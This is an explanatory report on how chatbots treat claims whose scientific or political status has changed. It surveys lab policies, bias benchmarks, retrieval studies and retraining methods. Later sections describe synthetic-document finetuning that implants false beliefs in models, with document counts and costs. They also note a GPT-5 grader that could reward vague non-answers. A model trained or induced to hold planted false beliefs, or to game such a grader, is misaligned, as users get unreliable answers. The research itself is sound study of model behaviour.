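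Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants balance on every question. Anthropic condemns "epistemic cowardice", which it defines as giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people, and it allows Claude to say that some things are false. OpenAI puts truthfulness at the same level as objectivity. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts leaving out some views as a form of bias in areas "where multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Leaving out a view that isn't legitimate would presumably not count, so a model could say flatly that vaccines don't cause autism.

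To apply any of these rules during a conversation, the model has to judge whether consensus is lacking, whether reasonable people disagree or whether a viewpoint is legitimate. Without a search tool, it bases that judgement on what it learned in training. If its training text treated the lab-leak hypothesis as a fringe idea, it could follow Anthropic's rule perfectly and still flatly dismiss the hypothesis. Changing the rule wouldn't help much, because the error is in the model's information about who disagrees.

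One of Anthropic's character traits for Claude is to withhold personal opinions on subjects such as abortion rights, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice. A list like this is more predictable than a general rule and doesn't depend on the model's idea of where consensus is lacking, at least for the topics on it. But developers have to notice new disputes in order to add them. The lead-in "such as" lets the model extend the list to similar topics, but it may leave out fluoride in drinking water, which doesn't closely resemble the listed ones.

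Examples could teach the boundary better than either approach if they covered hard cases. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 document with its predecessor and found them similar in practice, but complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations support the same answer. Such examples can't show a model which consideration should take priority when they conflict. A useful example for changes of status would ask about fluoride at the level used in American water, where a good reply has to be firmer about high doses than about low ones.

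### What the rules offer when a verdict may have changed

None of these passages on balance covers cases where a consensus has formed or broken up since the model's training. The closest guidance is about uncertainty. Anthropic wants Claude to express only as much confidence as the evidence warrants and to say when it doesn't know something. In its October 2026 rewrite, OpenAI likewise asks models to be transparent about what they know and don't know. The August version had added a section on the model's capabilities and limits.

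General honesty about limits can help, but a model still can't tell which of its verdicts need a warning.

Anthropic adds that Claude's confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. This is good advice for vaccines and autism. A model given the CDC's new wording from November 2025 could report it without changing its own answer, since the research hadn't changed.

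The same advice could also lead a model to defend an outdated conclusion. The 2017 guidelines on feeding peanuts to infants contradict what a model trained only on text from before 2015 would have learned. If that model were encouraged to disagree with officials, it might tell parents to keep avoiding peanuts. To tell the two cases apart, it would have to read the reasons for each change as well as the announcement. The peanut panel cites a trial missing from the model's training data, while the CDC page cites old reviews and a single result picked from a large table.

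### Older rules against misinformation

Anthropic's earlier constitution, published in 2023, consisted largely of short principles for comparing two replies. One of them directed the rating model away from replies that endorsed "misinformation" or expanded on "conspiracy theories". The rule was understandable for a new chatbot that might otherwise go along with anything a user said.

Both terms describe a claim's status, which can change, so the rule's result depends on how recent the rater's information is. A rating model trained on text from 2020 would probably have preferred a reply that dismissed a laboratory accident as the origin of COVID-19 over one that discussed it seriously. A model trained on more text from after May 2021 might not have penalized the serious reply. There is no public record of how Anthropic's rating model handled such a pair, so this is a risk in the design rather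 than a known fault in Claude.

The 2026 constitution relies less on short prohibitions. Anthropic says it generally prefers to cultivate judgement, partly because training a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. In its example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses emotions might conclude that it is the sort of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model trained to shut down every supposed conspiracy theory might become dismissive of unpopular hypotheses in general. This second example is an extrapolation from Anthropic's argument, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

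Labelled datasets can preserve an old verdict in the same way. COVID-HeRA, which Arkin Dharawat and colleagues released in 2020, sorts tweets about the pandemic by whether they contain misinformation and how much harm a reader who believed them might suffer. *Not cool, calm or collected* described its lab-leak labels as possibly obsolete. A filter trained on the original labels would keep flagging support for a laboratory origin as misinformation, no matter how much newer text the chatbot itself was trained on. Correcting the labels would require separating tweets about an accidental leak from tweets about a bioweapon, because the two claims now have a different status. No public evidence shows that a major chatbot developer used COVID-HeRA, so it illustrates how labels go out of date but doesn't explain any particular chatbot's answers.

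### How models treat divided questions in tests

Anthropic's even-handedness test, one of the larger published measurements, used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. Each pair contained similar requests from opposing sides, such as requests for persuasive essays for and against a policy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. A pair counted as even-handed if both replies engaged with the request in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. The test also recorded how often replies acknowledged the opposing side and how often the model refused.

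| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not stated in the text | Not stated in the text |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not stated in the text | Not stated in the text |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Grok 4 treated the two sides alike in nearly every pair but mentioned the other side in only about a third of its replies, so the two measures of balance are different. A model can be fair by arguing each side equally well on request, without hedging either argument.

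The scores can't be credited to fine-tuning alone. The Claude models received Anthropic's system prompt, which includes instructions on even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic warns that such prompts can make a noticeable difference. The models also differ in their pretraining text.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model balances the right questions. Anthropic chose the topics in advance, mostly from current American politics, and acknowledges that it did not try to anticipate changes in political debates. The grader checked whether the two sides got equal treatment, but not whether the question called for it. A model could pass while treating a newly disputed scientific question as settled, because no prompt would reveal the error.

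Graders can also disagree about what balance is. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a pattern in the disagreements. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies even though one only said that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, without doing what the user asked. Claude marked those pairs down. A developer who used GPT-5's grades as a reward could teach a model that a vague remark about complexity is enough.

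In "Arbiters of Ambivalence" (2025), Bhaktipriya Radharapu and colleagues built a "no-consensus" benchmark from scenarios on which people could be expected to disagree, each with two possible stances. They tested language models in three roles. The models could give nuanced assessments when they wrote open-ended answers, but they tended to take a stance when they acted as debaters or as judges of other answers.

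A model may therefore treat a question as divided when a user asks about it but still favour one side when rating another model's replies. Models do this rating in Constitutional AI, so a developer can't infer from a model's balanced answers that it will reward balance in its successor. The benchmark doesn't measure how large that effect would be in real training, where the rating model has a written principle to follow. It also doesn't cover questions that have changed status, because it uses only scenarios that were divided to begin with.

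### What experiments on fine-tuning have established

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's stance comes from deliberate attempts to change it. In "The political preferences of LLMs", David Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, and most of the models scored left of centre. Five models that had only been pretrained did not, but their answers were too incoherent for a firm comparison. Rozado then fine-tuned models on modest amounts of politically slanted text and moved them to chosen positions on the political spectrum, which showed that the same pretrained model could acquire quite different leanings.

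Fine-tuning could plausibly fix a question's contested status at an old date, because a verdict on whether a hypothesis is respectable is more like a political stance than like the height of a mountain. But Rozado set out to change the models' views, whereas a stale verdict would be a side effect of ratings collected for general purposes, so that work does not establish the effect. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model, one on ratings collected before May 2021 and the other on ratings collected afterwards. Any difference in how the copies described the lab-leak hypothesis would then come from the date of the ratings. No published experiment appears to have done this.

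### The missing test on the lab leak

There seems to be no systematic published test of how chatbots of different generations answer the lab-leak question. The early test by Sallam and colleagues covered only ChatGPT, with two attempts per question. Screenshots on social media are no substitute for such a test, since the wording, settings and use of web search vary.

Two attempts are too few when a chatbot's replies vary. If a model calls the hypothesis debunked in 20% of its replies, two attempts will miss this 64% of the time, but twenty will miss it only about 1% of the time. A good tester would also ask separate questions about an engineered virus, an unaltered virus and a deliberate release, and would record the model's best guess about the origin separately from its description of who disagrees.

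Researchers could test what fine-tuning contributes by comparing a chatbot with the pretrained model underneath it. Llama 2 would suit this well because Meta released both versions, and its pretraining text runs to September 2022, more than a year after the hypothesis became respectable. The pretrained version won't reliably answer questions, but researchers can measure the probability each version gives to "debunked" and "disputed" as endings to the same sentence. If the same word is more probable in both versions, the verdict probably comes from the pretraining text. If "debunked" is more probable only in the chat version, the fine-tuning examples or ratings are the more likely source.

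## Can web search correct a model's outdated view of a question?

Suppose a chatbot learned in training that the COVID-19 lab-leak hypothesis is a conspiracy theory, and a user asks it whether the theory has been debunked. Many web pages would correct the chatbot's view, but only if four steps succeed. The software has to run a search, and the search has to find pages that cover the current range of views. The model then has to accept those pages over what it learned in training, and its reply has to report where the pages disagree. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the user would get a corrected answer only 41% of the time. The 80% is invented, because no published test seems to have followed the same questions through all four steps, though there is some evidence about each step separately.

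### Deciding to search

OpenAI promises in its marketing that ChatGPT will choose when to search based on the question. The Tow Center argues that chatbots make this choice inconsistently, based on ChatGPT's answers to a question about Nicolás Maduro's capture. ChatGPT first denied the capture, which Wired called expected behaviour because the model's training cutoff was September 2024. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center replied in CJR that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in those two days. It called the first answer a product defect, since companies advertise search as the way to keep answers current.

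The Tow Center repeated this one question only once, and two more days of news coverage or an adjustment to the routing software could also have made a search more likely, so we can't estimate how often the decision whether to search goes wrong. Perplexity's spokesperson gave a different reason for its wrong answer, saying the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on the reply. If sensational questions generally get less effort, questions about claims that are moving from fringe to disputed will get worse answers, because those claims still sound like conspiracy theories.

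The lab-leak question gives routing software even less reason to search. A question about the capture of a president is obviously about an event, while "Has the lab-leak theory been debunked?" could come from any year since 2020. The software might also use the model's confidence to decide whether to search. In the earlier example of 9,000 old pages and 1,000 new ones, the model gave "debunked" a probability of 90%. If the software searched only when the most likely answer fell below 80%, it would not search here. It would search when the training text was evenly split, but in that case the model's answer may already reflect the disagreement. We don't know whether any product works this way.

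A user can get around the problem by telling the chatbot to search. But this mainly helps people who already suspect that its view is out of date, and they need the correction least.

### Finding sources

Once the software searches, its answer depends on which pages come back. For example, three kinds of page on the lab leak theory would each lead it to give the question a different status.

| Page | Whose view it carries | Status in a reply based on that page alone |
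|---|---|---|
| The White House's "Lab Leak" page | The US administration | Settled, in favour of a leak |
| The 2025 report of the WHO's advisory group | 27 appointed scientists | Inconclusive, with spillover from animals best supported |
| An encyclopedia article that follows the scientific literature, as Wikipedia's has for years | Most published scientists | A minority view that most scientists think unlikely |

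A filter for recent or official pages wouldn't help much here, because the White House and WHO pages are both recent and official. If the search returned only the White House page, the chatbot would go from calling the hypothesis debunked to calling it proven, which is hardly better.

A model's outdated view can also affect its search. Chatbots usually write their own queries, and a query such as "lab leak conspiracy theory debunked" is likely to return pages containing those words, including fact-checks from 2020. A query such as "COVID-19 origin assessments 2026" would probably return a better mix, but a model would write it only if it took into account that the assessments may have changed.

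Conflicting search results are common even on less political subjects. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 25% of general-knowledge questions return contradictory evidence, even when the question is unambiguous.

A model doesn't give every page it receives equal weight either. Isabelle Augenstein (2025), summarising her group's work in the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models checking real claims relied more on pages that closely resembled the query and on pages from fact-checking sites. She thinks models relied on the fact-checkers partly because of their direct, assertive style. Models also made more use of pages published after the claim, and were less faithful to long documents.

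For the lab-leak question, these habits conflict. A preference for later pages should help the model move beyond the 2020 verdict. But the model will probably favor a short page that states its conclusion bluntly, whether an old fact-check or the White House's page, over a long WHO report full of qualifications.

### Accepting the sources

A model can read a page and still give its old answer. In 2024, Marjanović and colleagues tested whether models do this and whether some kinds of fact are harder to correct than others. From Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, they drew 2,500 static facts with no recorded edits and 2,495 temporal facts with up to 23 edits each. They also used 694 disputable facts, on which Wikipedia editors had reversed one another's wording.

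Each question came with two passages. For disputable facts, the passages contained the two rival wordings. For the other questions, one passage was from Wikipedia and the other was a copy in which the researchers had replaced the answer with a similar but wrong one. Each model answered once without a passage and once with each passage. It counted as persuaded if it gave the passage's answer only after reading it, and as stubborn if it kept an answer that the passage contradicted.

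Marjanović and colleagues also wanted to know how unsettled a model's answers were to begin with. They had it answer each question ten times with some randomness, grouped answers that meant the same thing, and calculated how widely the probability was spread over the groups. This is called semantic entropy. Their persuasion score then compares the groups before and after the model reads a passage:

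persuasion = (1 / (R × U)) × sum over every pair (r, u) of KL(p_r, p_u)

Here r runs over the R groups of answers given without the passage, and u over the U groups given with it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. A high score means the passage changed the model's answers a lot, whether or not it improved them.

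Static facts turned out to be the easiest to change. The table gives the share of cases in which each model was persuaded.

| Kind of fact | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78% | 71% | 61% |
| Temporal | 61% | 52% | 45% |
| Disputable | 64% | 63% | 60% |

The number of edits was the best predictor of resistance to correction, although the relationship was fairly weak (a correlation of −0.27 with Llama 2's persuasion score). This is discouraging for anyone who relies on search to update a model, because the facts that change are the ones that need updating. Semantic entropy did not help predict resistance, since a model that gave several different answers was no more likely to accept a correction than one that always gave the same answer.

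Disputable facts are the category closest to contested status, and the result for them depends heavily on the model. The gap between static and disputable facts is 15 points for Llama 2, 8 for Mistral and 2 for Qwen2.

Keeping an old answer also accounts for only a minority of the failures. Given a passage, Llama 2 failed to give the passage's answer for 34% of temporal facts, but it kept its original answer in only 9% of cases and switched to a third answer in the others. A heavily edited Wikidata entry may concern a question with several true answers, such as which club a footballer has played for, and a passage that mentions more than one of them is harder to read correctly. If so, part of the effect doesn't come from what the model learned in training.

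All three models had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was small even in 2024. The researchers expected weaker effects in larger models, and Augenstein reports that larger models use retrieved text better on average. She adds that models reject real search results less often than tests with artificially altered passages suggest. Wikidata edits are a rough proxy for change, since an editor may only be fixing a mistake.

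Newer models can be very easy to sway, at least on matters of opinion. For *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) reworded 107 American debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website as neutral choices between two positions. The subjects ranged from gun control to whether golf is a sport. The models chose a side after reading no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mix or an even mix. Five models took the full test, and four others took only the ten debates on which those five disagreed most.

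A single argument could sometimes reverse a model's answer. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it sided against it every time. Adding one argument in favour cut this to 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved answers by more than 50 points on at least one debate.

The overall scores look much less dramatic, ranging from 5 to 11 on a scale from 0 to 100, partly because two-thirds of the scale's weight goes to argument sets that give the model no reason to switch. These sets are either evenly balanced or support the model's existing side. A model that started out certain and then always followed the majority of the arguments would score only 33. The averages also include debates on which the models hardly changed their views.

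Retrieved arguments can overcome a model's reluctance to take sides. When given no arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused to choose a position on gun control 83% of the time. When Triedman and Shmatikov supplied arguments, it stopped refusing on such topics, even if the arguments were evenly balanced. They suspect that Anthropic trained the model to avoid political opinions. If so, developers can't assume that a model fine-tuned to be cautious will remain cautious after a web search.

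These results don't contradict DYNAMICQA's. Model size probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B, barely larger than the DYNAMICQA models, was about as easily swayed on the full test as the 405B version. The kind of question may matter more. A model can remember a fact about a person and compare it with a passage, but there is no equivalent fact about whether schools should require uniforms. The status of the lab-leak hypothesis is somewhere in between, because who believes what is a factual matter but can't be looked up as a single entry. Neither study tested questions like that. MILLSTONE also forced a choice between two sides, so a model could not answer that people disagree.

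Still, recent models seem at least as likely to accept the White House page too readily as to ignore it. Triedman and Shmatikov warn that whoever controls an authoritative source could steer models' answers, and a government website has most of the usual signs of authority.

### Reporting disagreement

Even if the search returns all three pages from the table and the model takes them all into account, its reply can still state one page's conclusion as a fact. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues asked Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It found reliable pages that mentioned exceptions, such as severe allergies, but answered that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone.

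Their method, ConflictScore, measures how often this happens. A language model splits a reply into single claims and compares each claim with each source separately, marking the source as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. One measure is the share of claims in conflict. The other is the average, over all claims, of this ratio:

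contradicting sources / (supporting sources + contradicting sources)

Lower scores are better on both measures. Suppose a reply based on the three lab-leak pages claims that the virus came from an animal and that the first known cases were in Wuhan. Two pages broadly support the first claim and the White House page contradicts it, while all three support the second. Half of the claims are in conflict, and the average ratio is (1/3 + 0)/2, or about 0.17. If the reply said that most virologists favour an animal origin but the White House asserts a leak, both measures could fall to zero, because a source counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it.

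The method detects conflicts fairly well. On 2,293 test cases, it found 90% of the real conflicts and correctly reported no conflict for 98% of the claims without one. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to faulty labels in the test data, including outdated answers.

Liu and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting web pages on 100 contentious questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on the main subject of each question. With plain instructions, between 51% and 54% of the claims in the models' reports were in conflict. When the instructions asked the models to be cautious and acknowledge disagreements, between 50% and 52% were. More detailed rules about hedging and naming sources did no better overall, and raised Qwen3's figure to 56%.

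The software can count a balanced sentence as a conflict, so we can't conclude that half the claims in such reports are overconfident. For example, a careful writer might say that one source reports a benefit and another reports none. If the software splits this sentence into two claims, each can count as a conflict. The researchers suspect that this is why the most detailed instructions didn't help. They also didn't score any reports written by human experts, so we don't know how low a good score would be.

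ConflictScore also counts all sources equally, which is a bigger problem for contested status. Suppose a model finds the CDC's revised page on autism and the WHO's review of the research, and says that vaccines don't cause autism. The WHO's review supports the claim and the CDC's page disputes it, so the score gets worse. The model could improve its score by giving the two pages equal standing, but that would be false balance. A developer who trained a model to lower its score would therefore also need a way to weigh sources.

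Telling a model where its answer conflicts with its sources can still improve the answer. Liu and colleagues had four models answer questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with ten Google results to read. They then ran ConflictScore on each answer and let the model try again with a list of the conflicts. Accuracy was 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a prompt that only asked the model to pay attention to the evidence. When the first answer conflicted with a source, the second attempt corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers and made fewer than 4% of the right ones wrong.

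One of the spoiled answers was about chewing gum in Singapore. According to the answer key, only importing and selling gum is illegal. The model got this right at first, then switched to the wrong answer because several apparently authoritative pages said that chewing it was illegal too. Repetition could mislead a model about the lab leak in the same way, since many news stories repeat a single official statement.

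### Search tools and changed medical guidelines

TempoMed-Bench comes closer to testing the whole process because its questions concern medical advice that has changed. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, and ran the questions again. ToolUniverse is a collection of tools that includes searches of medical databases, and Biomni is a general research agent for biomedicine. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the question named the year of the current guideline and when it named the year of an older one.

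| Model | Search tools | Current guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

The changes range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 14. The largest gain was on older guidelines, which patients rarely need. On current guidelines, the largest gain was 5.6 points, for GPT-5 with ToolUniverse. With 721 questions, changes of 1 to 3 points could easily be due to chance.

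These figures may understate how much the tools helped. In the paper's main results, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 without tools both answered about 71% of the questions on current guidelines correctly, rather than the 78% and 80% in the table. Guan and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the table probably excludes answers that were unusable or "I don't know". In the main results, about 9% of GPT-4.1's answers were unusable, and about 11% of GPT-5's were either unusable or "I don't know". Leaving those out raises the scores to 78.1% and 79.8%, almost exactly the table's figures.

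It isn't clear whether the scores with tools also leave out unusable answers. If they do, the comparison is fair for the questions that each system answered, but it doesn't show any change in how often the systems failed to answer. If they count every question, the right baseline is 71%, and the tools improved accuracy on current guidelines in all four cases, by 6 to 15 points, which would be a fairly good result rather than a disappointing one. A count of unusable answers for each row would show which is true.

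Guan and colleagues blame the failures mainly on conflicts between retrieved documents. In one example, they say, GPT had found the right guideline, but other web results interfered. The published search log suggests another possible cause.

The question was what follow-up care a 2022 Spanish guideline recommends after drug treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract. A search for guidelines returned nothing, and a search of full-text papers found only a general review of such tumours in the stomach. The software found the right guideline in PubMed, but the log shows only its abstract, which describes the document as covering diagnosis and treatment but doesn't include the follow-up schedule. The other results were short extracts from web pages. One, from a copy of the guideline, contained a recommendation for closer follow-up in the two years after treatment stops, but the sentence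 was jumbled with an entry from the reference list.

The model therefore saw a fragment of the follow-up advice but, as far as we can tell from the log, never opened the guideline's full text. Conflicting documents may still have contributed to the error, but so may reading only part of the right one. We can't infer from one example what went wrong in the others, but this one suggests an easy improvement, which is for the model to open the full guideline before answering.

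The test also made searching easier than usual, because each question named an organisation and a year that the model could put into its query.

### Measuring agreement across a literature

A single web page can reflect just one group's view, so some researchers have tried to measure agreement across many papers. The superconductivity study, *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, does this in advance for a whole field. A chatbot could then consult the resulting map of agreement, which would be much faster than reading thousands of papers for each question.

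On the map, support for a given explanation varies a lot between materials, for instance between copper-based and iron-based superconductors, so "What causes high-temperature superconductivity?" has no single status even among physicists. A model whose search returned only one review article could easily miss this.

The researchers also tried to give more weight to influential papers and modern methods. Leaving out a constant that rescales the results, their formula is:

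adjusted support = original score × citations × average of e^(−0.05 × age of technique)

The average is over the techniques a paper uses, and a technique's age is the number of years from its introduction to 2026. This is a poor way to detect a recent change of opinion. If a 1995 paper used a technique from 1990 and a 2025 paper used one from 1960, the 1995 paper would count more than four times as much, given the same score and number of citations. Some of a paper's citations may also come from papers that reject its conclusions.

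For contested status, it would be more useful to weight papers by date or to compare separate periods. The study makes some comparisons by decade, which show support for explanations based on spin liquids, an unusual magnetic state, fading in recent decades. This matches what specialists in the field say. A running total would reflect such a change much more slowly, for the same reason that a model's training text does. There is no independent record of what physicists believed in each decade to check the map against.

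Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, take the other approach and search the literature separately for each claim. They used 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. Each claim is labelled "support" or "refute", so they could check their results. Some of the refuted claims were once accepted in print, such as planets that astronomers announced and later ruled out, so the test includes real changes of status.

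Ordinary retrieval slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with the experts on the 406 claims about interactions between proteins and similar molecules, from about 55% without searching to 52% with the abstracts of five retrieved papers. Even one abstract from the experts' own references raised agreement to only 60%. The model too often treated a lack of support in the abstracts as evidence against a claim. Perplexity made the same mistake about Maduro, and here it happened after a search.

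ProClaim, the researchers' own system, searches repeatedly. It extracts relevant facts from each paper and stores them in a file, noting whether each fact supports or contradicts the claim. It uses this file to guide the next search. A separate program scores how sufficient the evidence is, and the system stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds. On the same 406 claims, ProClaim's verdicts matched the experts' about 78% of the time.

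General-purpose agents did nearly as well as ProClaim. Agreement over all 718 claims, weighted by the number of claims in each database, was about 72% for ProClaim and 68% for both Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. The five-abstract method reached 47%. ProClaim and the two coding agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the coding agents beat ProClaim on two of the five databases. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting a model keep searching, and a smaller part from ProClaim's design.

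Even the best of these systems disagreed with the experts on more than a quarter of the claims, though the claims were short, technical and settled. The nuclear physics claims were the hardest. ProClaim matched the experts on 52% of them and gave no verdict on 36%.

The lab-leak hypothesis would be harder still to assess, because intelligence agencies mostly don't publish papers. A tally of the literature would reflect virologists' lean towards an animal origin but leave out the three US agencies that favour a laboratory. Ai and colleagues' system can also answer only "support", "refute" or "uncertain". It would have to call the lab-leak hypothesis "uncertain", the same answer it gives when it can't find enough papers.

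## Can developers correct the model itself by further training?

A web search leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model still gives an outdated verdict whenever the software doesn't search. Developers can also change the weights, in five main ways.

| Option | What the developer supplies | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| New model with a later cutoff | A full training collection | Everything the model has learned |
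| Continued pretraining | Recent text on all subjects | Many facts, each by a little |
| Weight editing | A sentence with a new ending | One stored association |
| Synthetic-document training | Thousands of generated documents that assert the new state of affairs | One topic and some of its implications |
| Unlearning | Questions and answers about a claim | How readily the model states the claim |

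Training a new model is the most thorough option, but a later cutoff only adds recent pages to the old ones. In the earlier invented example, a claim was called debunked on 9,000 pages and open on 1,000 newer ones. The developer would have to count each newer page 9 times to get the answer "open" half the time, and 81 times to get it 90% of the time. By comparison, The Pile repeats its copy of Wikipedia only three times.

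### Continued pretraining on recent text

In continued pretraining, a developer trains a finished model to predict more text, usually from after its cutoff. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using educational pages from web crawls between March 2024 and June 2025. They then tested the models on news events. On events after each model's original cutoff, five of the six improved, and the average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. This slightly overstates the improvement, because they reported the best of several training settings for each model. The models' general ability hardly changed.

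Many individual answers changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. On true/false questions about events after the cutoff, OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 25% of questions and from right to wrong on 13%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 16% and 14%. Some of these changes are probably due to guessing, but a developer who wants to correct a particular verdict can't count on further training to fix it.

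Recent crawls also contain a lot of old text. Only 30 to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls had not appeared in an earlier one. Suppose 35% of the pages about a claim are new and all describe it as open, while 90% of the rest still describe it as debunked. About 59% of the "recent" text would then give the old verdict. Öncel and colleagues think the revisited pages explain why most of the models also got better at questions about events before their cutoff. If so, the same pages would also reinforce an outdated verdict.

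*ScienceMeter* (2025) compared continued pretraining with four other ways of teaching models about new papers, including putting the abstract in the prompt. In computer science, the best methods preserved 85.9% of the claims a model already knew and acquired 71.7% of the new ones, though no single method did well on every measure. Each question about a paper, old or new, included the paper's title to avoid confusion when papers disagree. A model could therefore score perfectly without learning that a newer paper had overturned an older one.

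### Editing one fact in the weights

Weight editing is much narrower. Roughly, a layer in the model multiplies a pattern k, which represents a subject, by a weight matrix W to get a pattern v, which carries what the model associates with that subject. An editing method adds a change Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k produces a new association. A recent method, AlphaEdit, also requires Δk to be zero for a large sample of other subjects, so that their associations stay the same.

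Model editing suits facts that fit in one sentence with a replaceable ending, such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F". An editor could change "The lab-leak hypothesis is a conspiracy theory" to "The lab-leak hypothesis is a disputed explanation". But the model would also have to stop warning users about misinformation when they ask about the hypothesis, and describe who disagrees with whom. Its best guess about the virus's origin should stay the same, and it should still treat the bioweapon story as fringe.

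In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote detailed descriptions of worlds in which some false claim was true, broke each description into single-sentence edits and used AlphaEdit to apply them to Llama 3.3 70B. The edits often implanted one aspect or consequence of the claim, but the model didn't use it consistently in related tasks.

### Training on synthetic documents

Synthetic documents did much better. Anthropic's study, *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), describes the procedure. The researchers write a long description of a world in which the claim is true and extract its key facts. A language model then lists kinds of documents that might mention each fact, writes many of them, and revises them for realism and consistency. The researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents as if they were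 ordinary web text.

After further training on 40,000 documents per claim, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave answers consistent with a wide range of false claims, though not the most absurd ones. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve a physics problem. When the researchers showed it descriptions of the inverse cube and inverse square laws and asked which was true, it picked the inverse square law.

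Slocum and colleagues used 24 false claims to test how deep such changes go. They mixed the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model brought up the claim in answer to unrelated questions. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F also used that temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. For most claims, the trained models kept defending the claim through four rounds of argument with another model. Telling them that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense made only a slight difference. Models that had received the claim in a prompt often abandoned it under the same pressure.

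A late, concentrated round of training can therefore override older text, even when there is far more of it. Recipes that say 350°F, for example, presumably fill far more than 40,000 web pages. For the more plausible claims, 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each were enough for high scores on direct questions. Generating 40,000 documents cost $16 to $80 per claim, depending on the model that wrote them.

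"Belief" may not be the right word for the result. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that these tests can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing. For a chatbot's users, whether the model believes the claim matters less than whether its answer stays the same across different wordings and tasks.

### From settled to disputed

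None of these experiments tested whether training can move a claim from settled to disputed, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Both synthetic-document studies replaced a true claim with a false one. Slocum and colleagues had a language model judge which of the two claims each reply favoured, and discarded ambiguous replies. If a model had learned to say "experts disagree about this", its replies might all have been discarded.

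If developers adapted the method by having half the documents say that the virus came from a laboratory and half say that it came from an animal, the model might learn to assert each about half the time. The documents would instead need to describe the disagreement, including who holds each view and since when. That should suit the method fairly well, since Slocum and colleagues found that stating a claim clearly and consistently mattered much more than making the documents look realistic.

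It would be harder to control how far the change spreads. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a small study posted on a forum, tests whether teaching a model about a newly discovered planet also makes it predict new astronomy textbooks. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the changes spread to related claims but also to unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion was steadier on unrelated claims but didn't always update the related ones. With the lab leak, too much spread could lead a model to call the bioweapon story disputed, while too little might leave it calling the lab leak "debunked" whenever the question came up indirectly.

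A direct test would take few resources. Researchers could train a model on documents about a real change of status, then measure its best guess, its account of who disagrees, and its treatment of neighbouring fringe claims and settled questions. Its treatment of those claims and questions would show whether the training had produced false balance.

### Removing a retracted claim

Unlearning trains a model to stop producing a claim. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, August 2026) tested this on retracted science. To illustrate the problem, the paper shows OLMo 3 7B confidently repeating a superseded claim without properly accounting for developments since publication.

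The researchers found 91 papers in Dolma, the training data for the OLMo models, that journals had since retracted. GPT-5 extracted 141 claims from these papers and wrote questions about each in four formats, including true/false and multiple choice. The researchers divided the questions into two sets covering the same claims. They used one set for unlearning and tested on both, to see whether unlearning had removed the claims themselves or only the answers to particular questions.

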